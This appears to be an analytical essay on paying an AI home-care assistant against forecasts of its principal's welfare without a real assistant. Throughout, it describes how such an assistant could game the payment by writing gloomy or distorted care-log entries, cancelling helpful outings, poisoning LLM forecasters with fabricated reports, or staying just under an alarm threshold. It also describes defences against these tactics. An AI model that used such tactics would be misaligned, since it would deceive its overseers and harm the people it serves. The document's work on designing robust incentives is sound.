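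The ledger therefore needs a column for whether the assistant could change the fact, but no record-keeping system can fill that column in. To show that a live input would have been the same without the assistant, the payer has to know something about life without the assistant, which is what the forecast was meant to supply. The assistant obviously can't change the weather, but it could change sleep, spending and doctor's visits, so for those inputs the payer must again choose between dropping the input and estimating the value it would have had.

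### What freezing costs

Suppose a forecast from frozen inputs is right on average, with an error spread of 12 points. Its mean squared error is 12² = 144. A forecast that also uses live inputs has a spread of only 9, but the assistant's influence makes it 5 points too low on average, so its mean squared error is

9² + 5² = 81 + 25 = 106

A payer who chooses the more accurate forecast therefore chooses the contaminated one, and credits the assistant with an average of 11 points for 6 points of real help. The live forecast would remain the more accurate one until the contamination reached √(144 − 81), or about 7.9 points.

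In practice, the payer couldn't calculate the 106. A test on people who have no assistant would give errors of 144 and 81, which would make the live forecast look even better.

The ranking changes if the payer averages the credit over several people, because averaging shrinks errors that are independent from person to person but not contamination that is the same in every home.

| People averaged | Mean squared error, frozen | Mean squared error, live |
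|---|---|---|
| 1 | 144 | 106 |
| 2 | 72 | 65.5 |
| 3 | 48 | 52 |
| 100 | 1.4 | 25.8 |

From three people upwards, the frozen forecast is more accurate as well as safer.

Freezing the forecaster's inputs lets an assistant company gain more by choosing its clients. A company that knew exactly how each of ten people would do alone could gain 18.5 unearned points by choosing among frozen forecasts with a spread of 12, compared with 13.9 if the spread were 9. A payer who freezes the inputs should therefore also decide who gets an assistant.

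### How well earlier data predict a life

The accuracy lost by freezing depends on how well a person's past predicts her future. Researchers usually report this as R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than giving everyone the average.

Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) report the largest test so far in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*. They used data up to age 9 from an American study that has followed children since birth to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, training up to 15,160 models for each outcome. The median R² was very low, at 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the selected model did no better than predicting the average. The most predictable outcome was whether the child's main caregiver was married to the other biological parent, with an R² of 0.63. The R² for household income was 0.53.

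Experts hadn't done much better in a 2017 contest that used the same study. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* reports that the best scores were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for a parent being laid off.

Some details are more encouraging for a payer. The principal is an adult, and outcomes that concerned only a parent had a median R² of 0.11, compared with 0.02 for those that concerned only the child. Scores that combined several questions were also more predictable than single answers, with medians of 0.06 and 0.02. A payer would usually need a forecast months ahead instead of six years ahead. For the typical outcome, a rule with one well-chosen variable came within 0.01 of the winning model's R², so a payer might lose almost no accuracy by using a frozen rule simple enough for anyone to check.

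Wellbeing is hard to predict, even though many of its causes are known. In *Machine learning in the prediction of human wellbeing*, Oparina, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) analysed the life satisfaction of more than a million people in Germany, the UK and the United States. The usual variables, such as age, health and income, gave an R² between 0.10 and 0.14. Using nearly all the variables in the surveys raised it to about 0.30, which they consider the practical maximum for survey data. Most of those variables came from the same survey as the wellbeing score, so a forecast from older data would be less accurate. But they also left out other questions about wellbeing and mental health, and the principal's own earlier scores should improve a payer's forecast a good deal.

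*Building machine learning prediction models for well-being using predictors from the exposome*, a study of a Dutch twin register, comes close to measuring the trade-off directly. Models using reports by the participants and their parents, covering childhood to adulthood, had an R² of 0.702. Models using neighbourhood data linked to postcodes had an R² of 0.047, and those using genetic scores had an R² of approximately zero. An assistant can't change a person's genes and has little influence over their neighbourhood, but those inputs predicted almost nothing. Optimism and social support were among the best predictors, and an assistant that talks to the person every day could affect both.

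If principals' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, these values of R² translate into error spreads through 15√(1 − R²).

| Evidence | R² | Error spread in points |
|---|---|---|
| Typical outcome six years ahead | 0.03 | 14.8 |
| Postcode data, Dutch twins | 0.047 | 14.6 |
| Wellbeing from nearly all survey variables | 0.30 | 12.5 |
| Personal and parental reports, Dutch twins | 0.702 | 8.2 |

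A frozen spread of 12 is thus rather optimistic unless the principal's earlier scores are informative, and a live spread of 9 is plausible.

Asking people about their plans can improve a forecast more than collecting additional records. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 147 researchers predicted which Dutch adults would have a child within three years. Models were scored on F1, which is high only if a model finds most of the births with few false alarms. The best model trained on a survey of roughly a thousand people scored 0.76, compared with 0.59 for the best model trained on government records of about four million people. Births were more common in the survey sample, which inflates the survey model's score, but that model also had the lower error when both predicted the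 same people.

Much of the survey's advantage came from one question, which asked people whether they intended to have children. A simple model that used only those answers scored 0.64, and the two survey models that Sivak and colleagues retrained without them did substantially worse. Plans that the principal describes in an interview before the assistant arrives are frozen inputs of the same kind.

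Better data won't remove all of the error. *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* separates irreducible error, which would remain even with the best possible rule for the available data, from learning error, which comes from failing to find that rule. Sivak and colleagues simulated a population in which only chance in conception, pregnancy and contraception was hidden from the model. The model's F1 for the survey was between 0.86 and 0.94, depending on how many births they attributed to failed contraception. Freezing adds to the irreducible error because the data leave out everything that happens after the first day.

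### How clinical trials use such forecasts

Medical researchers already use information collected before treatment to predict how a patient would do without it. The European Medicines Agency has issued an opinion on one such method, PROCOVA, in which a model built on historical data independent of the trial predicts each participant's outcome on placebo. Statisticians then use the prediction to adjust the trial's results. *Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery and Development* reports that US guidance from 2023 also permits predictions of this kind if the researchers lock the model before they learn who received which treatment.

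*Assessment of AI‐generated digital twin (DT) methodology on reduction of treatment effect* (Wang, Florian and colleagues, 2025) tested PROCOVA on a trial of 453 people with early Alzheimer's disease. The correlation between the predictions and the patients' actual decline over 96 weeks was 0.36 on one scale and 0.31 on another. Using the predictions removed about 11% of the unexplained variation, enough to run a similar trial with 5–10% fewer patients. The researchers worked for the drug company AbbVie and for Unlearn.AI, which sells the method, so they had little reason to understate the benefit.

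Predictions this weak are safe in a trial because the trial still has a randomly chosen placebo group. If the model predicts 5 points too high for everyone, the error is the same in both groups and doesn't change the difference between them. Poulet, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-powered Inference for Clinical Trials*, likewise give every treated patient a predicted untreated "twin" but keep two randomised groups. *Causal inference and digital twins* describes proposals to replace part of the placebo group with simulated patients, which would need much stricter validation. The payment scheme goes further still, because it replaces the whole comparison group with a forecast and pays on the result for each person.

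### Later information that carries no trace of the action

A frozen forecast also leaves out later events that the assistant had nothing to do with, such as the principal's sister winning a lottery and paying for a better flat. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to include such events in the baseline, the forecast that a result is measured against. In the paper's example, Alice plays football badly with strangers but wins because one of her teammates, Megan, is excellent. Alice couldn't have known this beforehand, and if the baseline assumes an average teammate, she gets credit for the win. If the baseline includes Megan's skill, which Alice didn't cause, the forecast is already a win and Alice gets almost no credit.

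Nobody has to tell the algorithm which later facts are safe. It trains several models together:

1. One model reads the record of the whole episode and condenses it into a summary, Φ.
2. Another predicts the outcome from Φ and from X, which is what the agent knew before acting.
3. A third tries to guess the agent's action, A, from Φ and X.

Training rewards the summary Φ for improving the outcome prediction and penalises it for making the action A easier to guess. Mesnard and colleagues prove that if Φ is independent of A given X, subtracting the predicted outcome doesn't bias the agent's learning. The remaining noise is no larger than with a baseline that uses X alone.

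In one experiment, the agent saw a number between −10 and 10 and had to choose a matching number. Its reward was lower the further apart the two numbers were, and also contained random noise. The agent then received feedback that mixed the number, its choice and the noise. As the noise grew, the standard method performed much worse, while the new method was largely unaffected. When Mesnard and colleagues weakened the penalty for revealing the action, performance collapsed.

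They describe the extreme case as learned helplessness. If the baseline includes everything the feedback reveals about the choice, it accounts for the whole reward, and the agent learns that nothing it does matters. An assistant whose forecast rises by as much as the principal's score is in the same position. A milder version appeared even with the full penalty. When there was almost no noise, the summary still contained some information about the action, and the method attributed some of the agent's own success to chance.

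Several obstacles stand between these experiments and a forecast of welfare:

- **The action has to vary.** If the assistant always does the same thing in a given situation, the third model can guess the action from X alone. The summary then can't improve the guess, so it passes the test however much of the assistant's work it contains. The payer would have to make assistants vary their behaviour at random.
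- **The method needs a lot of data.** Mesnard and colleagues tested it in simple simulated worlds, in one of which the standard method needed about three billion steps to succeed 80% of the time. The new method was much faster, but a thousand homes produce only 12,000 monthly scores a year.
- **The guesser has to be good.** A weak one will miss subtle traces, such as a slightly gloomier tone in the care log. It also has to learn again whenever the assistant adopts a new tactic.
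- **The proof covers one action at a time.** *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that the method counts the agent's own future actions as luck. A payer would need a summary that is independent of everything the assistant has done since it arrived.

In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) question whether the method correctly separates skill from luck even in simple cases. They built a small test in which an agent's first move leads either to a branch where its last move decides the reward or to one where a coin toss does. On the coin-toss branch, the last move deserves no credit, but only their own method and the standard comparison with the expected reward gave it none. They also argue that Mesnard's method and its relatives lack a basis in formal causal models. Mesnard and colleagues prove that their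 estimate is a counterfactual average, but only under exact independence and a further assumption about the causal structure.

Misplaced credit in a single episode matters more for payments than for incentives. Incentives depend mostly on the average, and these errors can cancel out over many episodes, but a company with only one client would receive or lose money by luck.

### Comparing live and frozen forecasts

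To measure contamination, the forecaster's operator can give the assistant to some people at random and not to others, and make both a live and a frozen forecast for everyone. Then

gap = live forecast − frozen forecast

contamination = average gap with the assistant − average gap without it

Suppose the average gap is −1 among people without an assistant, because a hard winter has lowered the live forecasts, and −3 among people with one. The winter affected both groups, so the assistant accounts for the remaining −2. Errors in the frozen forecasts also cancel on average, because people were assigned to the groups at random. The operator could randomise the starting dates and use the people still waiting as the comparison, so that no one is permanently denied an assistant.

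The number of people needed in each group follows from the standard formula, for an 80% chance of detecting a real shift and a 5% risk of a false alarm:

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² × (spread of the gap / shift)²

With a spread of 10 points and a shift of 2, this is 15.7 × 25, or about 390 people per group.

| Average shift to detect | People per group |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 63 |
| 2 points | about 390 |
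| 1 point | about 1,570 |
| 0.24 points | about 27,000 |

The last row shows an assistant that lowers the forecast by 12 points for only 2% of its principals. Comparing live forecasts alone would also work, but if they varied by 12 points from person to person, detecting a 2-point shift would take about 565 people per group. The frozen forecast is useful here for the same reason as in a clinical trial, even when it is too inaccurate to base rewards on.

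An average shift of zero doesn't prove the forecast is action-independent. If outings raise the live forecast by 4 points and gloomy notes lower it by 4, an assistant that does both will show no shift, but it still earns more by cancelling the outings. To detect this, the operator would have to randomise what the assistant does as well as whether it is present, for example by having a different model write the notes in half the homes.

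If the payer keeps the live forecast and corrects it by the measured shift, the total payment is right, but each assistant still has an incentive to lower its own forecast. Suppose the check finds an average shift of −2 points, so the payer adds 2 points to every forecast. Among several hundred homes, one assistant's notes barely change that average, so an assistant that lowers its own forecast by another 3 points keeps nearly all of the gain.

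### Testing the comparison people

The check fails if the assistant also affects the people who don't have one, as when the neighbour shares the meals. O'Riordan and Gilligan-Lee (2024) offer a test for this in *Spillover Detection for Donor Selection in Synthetic Control Models*. Using data from the months before the assistant arrives, the analyst fits a model that predicts each comparison person's score from the whole group's scores a month earlier. The analyst then uses the model to predict their scores for the first month after the assistant arrives, and drops anyone whose actual score falls outside, say, the range that should contain it 80% of the time. For example, the analyst would drop the neighbour if her predicted range was 51 to 57 and she scored 58.

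At that setting, the test also drops about one unaffected person in five by chance. This does little damage unless the people dropped were the only ones who resembled the principal in some important way.

O'Riordan and Gilligan-Lee ran the test on 2,000 simulated data sets, each with 1,000 possible comparison cases, of which 80% had suffered a spillover of −2. Using all the cases produced an average error of 1.6 in the estimated effect. With low or moderate noise, the test did almost as well as knowing which cases were unaffected. It failed when the noise was as large as the spillover, although averaging the data over five periods at a time largely fixed this. It also gave wrong results when an outside change coincided with the intervention. If a heatwave began in the assistant's first month, the test would discard people whom only the heat had affected.

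They also repeated the German reunification study with an artificial country in the comparison pool. They created its data by adding noise to West Germany's own figures, so the data contained the full effect of reunification. The method gave this country a large weight because it tracked West Germany so closely, which pushed the estimated effect of reunification towards zero. Choosing by fit had selected the contaminated comparison, as choosing by mean squared error did with the live forecast. The test correctly removed the artificial country, and the estimate returned to roughly its original value.

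## What does using several different forecasters achieve?

Using several forecasters reduces random error slightly, and it prevents steering only while the agent can influence fewer than half of them. Averaging reduces the errors forecasters make without interference, because some are too high and others too low. Errors the agent causes, for instance by writing gloomy notes in the care log, don't cancel because they all shift the forecasts in the direction the agent wants.

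### How many independent forecasters is an ensemble worth?

Suppose a payer averages *n* forecasts, each with an error spread of σ, and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ. The variance of the summed errors has *n* terms of σ² and n(n − 1) terms of ρσ². Dividing the total by n² gives the variance of the average:

σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

With independent forecasters it would be σ²/n. The effective number of forecasters is the number of independent ones whose average would be just as precise:

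effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) applies this formula to language models that judge answers and shows that the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.77, the average Spiro reported for three forecasting models, the limit is 1.30.

| Forecasters | Effective number at ρ = 0.77 | Error spread at ρ = 0.77 | Error spread at ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
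| 1 | 1.00 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 1.18 | 9.2 | 5.8 |
| 5 | 1.23 | 9.0 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 1.26 | 8.9 | 3.2 |
| Unlimited | 1.30 | 8.8 | 0.0 |

Spiro estimates that three models are worth about 1.3 independent ones, but at a correlation of 0.77 that is the limit for any number of models. Part of that correlation comes from events that nobody could have predicted, and averaging can't remove that part either. Correlations are lower in some tasks. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models sorted software packages with a correlation of about 0.52, which made them worth roughly 1.6 independent ones.

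Random error matters most to the payment scheme when a company can choose its clients. If a company knew exactly how each of ten people would do alone, it could gain 15.4 unearned points by exploiting the errors of a single forecaster when choosing among them, if those errors had a spread of 10 points. At ρ = 0.77, averaging three forecasters would reduce the gain to 14.2 points, and adding more could not reduce it below 13.5.

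The formula also assumes that errors average zero. If every forecaster predicts 5 points too low for widows, so does their average.

### What ensembles of language models have achieved

Tests on real tasks show modest benefits. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions and took the most common answer to each. This majority vote scored 0.843, where 1 means every answer is right, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

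In Manrique and colleagues' results, majority voting beat 11 of the 15 models, whose average score was about 0.75. They conclude that voting doesn't help, but it would help a payer who didn't know which model was best. They also say that the models collectively know the answers, because at least one was right on 98.4% of the questions. That is weak evidence, because each question had four options, and at least one of 15 models guessing independently at random would be right 98.7% of the time.

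Scoring essays is closer to scoring welfare, because the result is a number from 0 to 100. In *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) compared marks from three leading models with staff marks on 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. The three models' marks all clustered around 61. On the assignments reserved for testing, their weighted average was 11.6 points too high for work that staff marked below 50 and 11.9 points too low for first-class work.

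Averaging couldn't correct this because the models made the same mistake. After allowing for the staff mark, their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.78. Some of that correlation may come from real quality that the models detected but the staff mark didn't reflect, since human markers often disagree. The weighted average was no more accurate than the best single model at any university, but the best model differed between universities. Corsi and colleagues therefore describe the average as insurance against choosing the wrong model. They also found that the models agreed with each other most at the university where they matched staff marks least.

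### Choosing models that differ

A payer can get more from an ensemble by choosing models that make different mistakes. Aitchison and colleagues use an exact identity to explain why:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − average squared distance of the members from their average

Suppose the principal would score 56 alone and two forecasters predict 50 and 58. Their squared errors are 36 and 4, which average 20. Each forecast is 4 points from their average of 54, so their mean squared distance from it is 16. The squared error of the average is therefore 20 − 16 = 4. If both had predicted 54, each forecast would already have had a squared error of 4, and averaging them would not have reduced it.

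In a test by Aitchison and colleagues, the best team of five forecasts contained two from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 ranked only third on its own, but the best team without it scored about 1.7 points lower, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because each could largely replace the other. The researchers chose the team on the same questions they used to score it and reported no confidence intervals, so the exact margins may not hold elsewhere.

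Choosing models only because they differ can reduce accuracy. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) tested 12 models on true-or-false medical questions. Its method starts with the most informative model and repeatedly adds the one that contributes most new information about the right answer. Five models chosen this way had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. A rival method that put more weight on avoiding overlap picked several weak models, and its error rate levelled off at around 17.3%.

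Turkmen and colleagues found correlations of about 0.7 to 0.8 between models in the same family and 0.4 to 0.5 between models from different families. They also prove that no way of combining correlated models can reduce the error rate below a certain level. If each model is right 80% of the time and the correlation in their formula is 0.55, even an unlimited number of models combined would be wrong about 13% of the time.

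Weighting the models can help too. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) divided 70 forecasters into 16 comparison groups, some of them overlapping, and looked for pairs of weaker models that could match the strongest model in their group. They learned the weights from earlier questions and found such a pair in 11 groups. In all 16, a pair came within 5% of the strongest model's Brier score. Each group offered about 70 pairs on average, so luck may account for some of the successes. Adding more models did not consistently improve the results.

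A payer could learn such weights only from people without assistants. Unequal weights also let an agent move the reference further by corrupting the forecaster with the most weight. If one of five forecasters has a weight of 0.6, lowering its forecast by 10 points lowers the reference by 6 points, compared with 2 under equal weights.

### How far an agent can move the median

The median, the middle forecast when they are sorted, is harder to manipulate than the average. Suppose five forecasters predict 54, 55, 56, 57 and 58, and the assistant pushes some of them down to 40. In the table, it pushes down the highest ones, because that lowers the median and the average the most.

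| Forecasts pushed to 40 | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | 56.0 |
| The highest | 55 | 52.4 |
| The two highest | 54 | 49.0 |
| The three highest | 40 | 45.8 |

With an odd number of forecasters, the median forecast stays within the range of the untouched forecasts as long as the agent steers fewer than half. Once the agent steers a majority, it controls the median completely, and the average is safer.

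Even below that limit, the median depends on the assistant's actions. The assistant gains a point by pushing down the highest forecast, and it would gain more if the honest forecasts were further apart.

Taking the median does not protect against a change that affects every forecast. If all five forecasters read the care log and its gloomy entries lower each prediction by 6 points, the median also falls by 6 points, and no forecast looks unusual beside the others.

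Using different models as forecasters doesn't prevent corruption if they react to the same text in the same way. Zhang and Stadie tested four models from different companies on prediction-market questions, and one fabricated report reversed between 73% and 77% of each model's forecasts that had opposed it. Lu and Zhang had a Qwen model write false articles and showed them to a forecaster built on Llama. Five articles per question flipped 76% of the eligible forecasts. An assistant could therefore write for one forecaster and change the forecasts of several others without knowing which models they used.

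### Many agents searching the same records

For this reason, different inputs matter more than different models. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, recommends reporting how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps as well as how much the models differ. It cites work in which forecasters with separate pieces of evidence avoided herding and revised their forecasts more than forecasters who all saw the same evidence.

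In the multi-agent systems that Zhang and Stadie tested, many agents search a single archive, and their wide searches found the fabricated report in about 90% of runs. Averaging the agents' forecasts did little to remove its influence. When Zhang and Stadie showed the forecasters the report, it changed the decision in 60% of single-search forecasts, 39% of forecasts by individual agents in the AIA Forecaster, and 34% of that system's final forecasts. Most of the improvement over a single search came from the agents' wider reading.

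The system's supervisor sometimes made matters worse. In 180 runs where the system did its own searching, the supervisor overruled the agents' average 15 times. In 11 of those cases, it moved the forecast towards the false report, which its own extra searches had also found.

Wide searching also benefits an author who covers a subject from several angles. Zhang and Stadie tested a forecaster that makes a single search. It found at least one of four reports in 25% of cases when all four told an invented event in the same way, and in 59% when they presented it as different kinds of story, such as company earnings or the wider economy. A home-care assistant produces that variety in the course of its work, because it writes about meals, sleep, moods and visitors.

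### Giving each forecaster different evidence

If each forecaster reads only part of the evidence, one false item can't reach them all. Lu and Zhang tried this by making one forecast from each article that passed the relevance filter and another from no articles, then taking the median.

| False articles per question | Flipped, ordinary forecaster | Flipped, one forecast per article |
|---|---|---|
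| 1 | 56% | 18% |
| 5 | 74% | 52% |

With one false article, the flip rate was close to chance. With five, most of the roughly seven forecasts came from false articles, so those forecasts determined the median. Without an attack, the method improved the forecaster's Brier score from 0.250 to 0.222, because Lu and Zhang's small models tended to overestimate the chance of an event when they read many articles together.

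Zhang and Stadie used partitioned retrieval, splitting the archive at random into eight parts, running one forecast on each and taking the median. One fabricated report reversed 82% of opposing forecasts when all eight runs read it, but only 14% when a single run did. Four such reports, each with a different angle, landed in several parts and raised the rate to 38%.

They also tested a filter in which the forecasting model judged each passage and discarded those it considered fabricated. The filter removed nearly every invented report but only 35% of genuine articles in which the attacker had changed one fact. These altered articles reversed 32% of opposing forecasts, fewer than the invented reports did, and the filter did not lower that rate.

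The two defences worked better together because each countered the attack that defeated the other. The table shows the share of opposing forecasts that reversed. About 9% reversed by chance when Zhang and Stadie simply reran the eight forecasts.

| False articles in the archive | Partitioning alone | Partitioning and filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 invented | 15% | 11% |
| 4 invented, from different angles | 38% | 11% |
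| 4 altered genuine articles | 17% | 7% |
| 8 altered genuine articles | 18% | 14% |
| 16 altered genuine articles | 26% | 18% |

The combined defence worked against four articles but failed against sixteen, by a criterion Zhang and Stadie had set before the run. The rise from 7% to 18% was measured on 42 questions, so its size is uncertain.

Even when nobody attacked, the protection changed 29% of the ordinary system's decisions, compared with 9% for a simple rerun. It also discarded 39% of the genuine passages it read, and each forecast needed 48 calls to a language model. Zhang and Stadie found no measurable loss of accuracy, but their test was too small to detect a difference of a few percentage points.

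The systems in that study search the open web, which nobody can partition, whereas a payer can control the file its forecasters read. But if the payer split the records by entry into eight parts, an assistant that writes one entry a day, or thirty a month, would average almost four in each part and so would influence nearly every forecast. A filter for invented events wouldn't catch much either if the assistant distorted real ones, for example by writing "left her lunch" when she had eaten half.

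Splitting the records by source would work better. One forecaster might read only the care log, another the pharmacy record, and a third the sister's account, while two more read different parts of the file from before the assistant arrived. Gloomy entries in the care log would then affect only one of the five forecasts. Real help could still change several, because the pharmacy record and the sister's account also reflect what the assistant does. The payer would have to count every forecaster whose inputs the assistant can influence, whether by writing them or by changing the facts they record, and keep that number below half.

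The median then also loses some true information. If the sister really stops visiting for reasons unrelated to the assistant, the forecaster that reads her account may be the only one to learn of it, and the median will barely change. Zhang and Stadie found that partitioning similarly reduced their system's response to a genuine new article by about a third.

### Disagreement as an alarm

A payer could compare a forecast made from frozen inputs with one made from live inputs, rather than combine them, and investigate when the live forecast is much lower. Lu and Zhang similarly recommend that forecasting systems report more uncertainty when forecasts disagree, rather than settle on the median, but they didn't test this.

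The comparison has to happen outside the models, because a single model's final number may not show that the records it read contradicted each other. When Zhang and Stadie gave forecasters two fabricated reports that pointed in opposite directions, 83% of the written explanations mentioned the conflict, but none of the 614 explanations expressed doubt about the direction. The forecasts were also more decisive than they had been without either report.

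An alarm for one home would miss most moderate steering. Suppose the gap between the two forecasts normally averages zero, with a standard deviation of 10 points. To limit false alarms to 5% of months, the payer could raise an alarm only when the live forecast was at least 16.4 points below the frozen one. An assistant that lowered the live forecast by 6 points would trigger the alarm in only 15% of months. If 100 assistants out of 1,000 did this, the payer would get about 15 real alarms and 45 false ones a month.

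Shared errors help an alarm, because they cancel when one forecast is subtracted from the other. The payer should therefore run the same model on both sets of inputs for an alarm, but look for different models for an average. An alarm still wouldn't reveal the cause of the gap, since a broken hip, a sister who has moved away and a misleading care log can each lower the live forecast by 20 points.

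The payer's response to an alarm also affects the agent's incentives. If the payer normally uses the live forecast and switches to the frozen one when the alarm sounds, an agent that can predict both will stop just short of the threshold and keep up to 16 points of unearned credit. Lowering the threshold reduces that gain, and at a threshold of zero the payer always uses whichever forecast is higher.

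### Paying against the highest forecast

Using the highest of several forecasts as the reference is cautious because the agent gains from a low reference. If five forecasters each predict 56 and the agent pushes four of the forecasts down to 40, the reference is still 56. The agent has to lower all five to gain anything.

Real forecasts differ by chance, however, and the highest is usually too high. If five forecasts have independent, normally distributed errors, the largest error averages 1.16 standard deviations above zero. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the rule credits the assistant with about 11.6 points too little on average, so an assistant that improved the principal's score by 6 would receive an average credit of −5.6. The shortfall is smaller when the errors are correlated, because shared errors don't widen the gaps between forecasts. At a correlation of 0.77, it is about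 5.6 points.

To keep companies from refusing the contract, the payer could subtract a constant 11.6 points from the highest forecast, after checking the figure on people without assistants.

Because the forecasts differ by chance, the assistant can also gain without lowering all five. Any one of them may be the highest, so pushing one far down lowers the reference on average. The table gives the average fall in the reference when the assistant pushes randomly chosen forecasts far down, assuming independent errors with a spread of 10.

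| Forecasts pushed far down, out of five | Average fall in the median | Average fall in the highest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 8.5 | 3.2 |
| 3 | No limit | 6.0 |
| 4 | No limit | 11.6 |
| 5 | No limit | No limit |

The highest forecast is harder to push down than the median, but much easier to push up. Suppose all five forecasters predict 56, and one uses activity records. If the assistant persuades the principal to join a walking group, that forecaster may raise its prediction by 8 points. The median stays at 56, but the highest forecast rises to 64, so an assistant measured against the highest forecast loses 8 points of credit for good work.

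Using the higher of one frozen and one live forecast limits both effects. Suppose both forecasts are right on average, and their errors have a spread of 12 for the frozen one and 9 for the live one. Suppose also that the gap between the two forecasts has a spread of 10. The higher forecast is then 4.0 points too high on average. After the payer deducts those 4.0 points, the reference's errors have a spread of 9.8, which is nearly as good as the live forecast alone.

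The assistant can't gain more than 4.0 points on average by steering the live forecast, because the frozen forecast stays in place however low the live one goes. If gloomy notes lowered the live forecast by 6 points, the assistant would gain 2.3 points instead of 6. If outings raised the live forecast by 4 points, it would lose 2.3 points instead of 4. Using the frozen forecast alone would reduce both figures to zero, but the spread would be 12 instead of 9.8.
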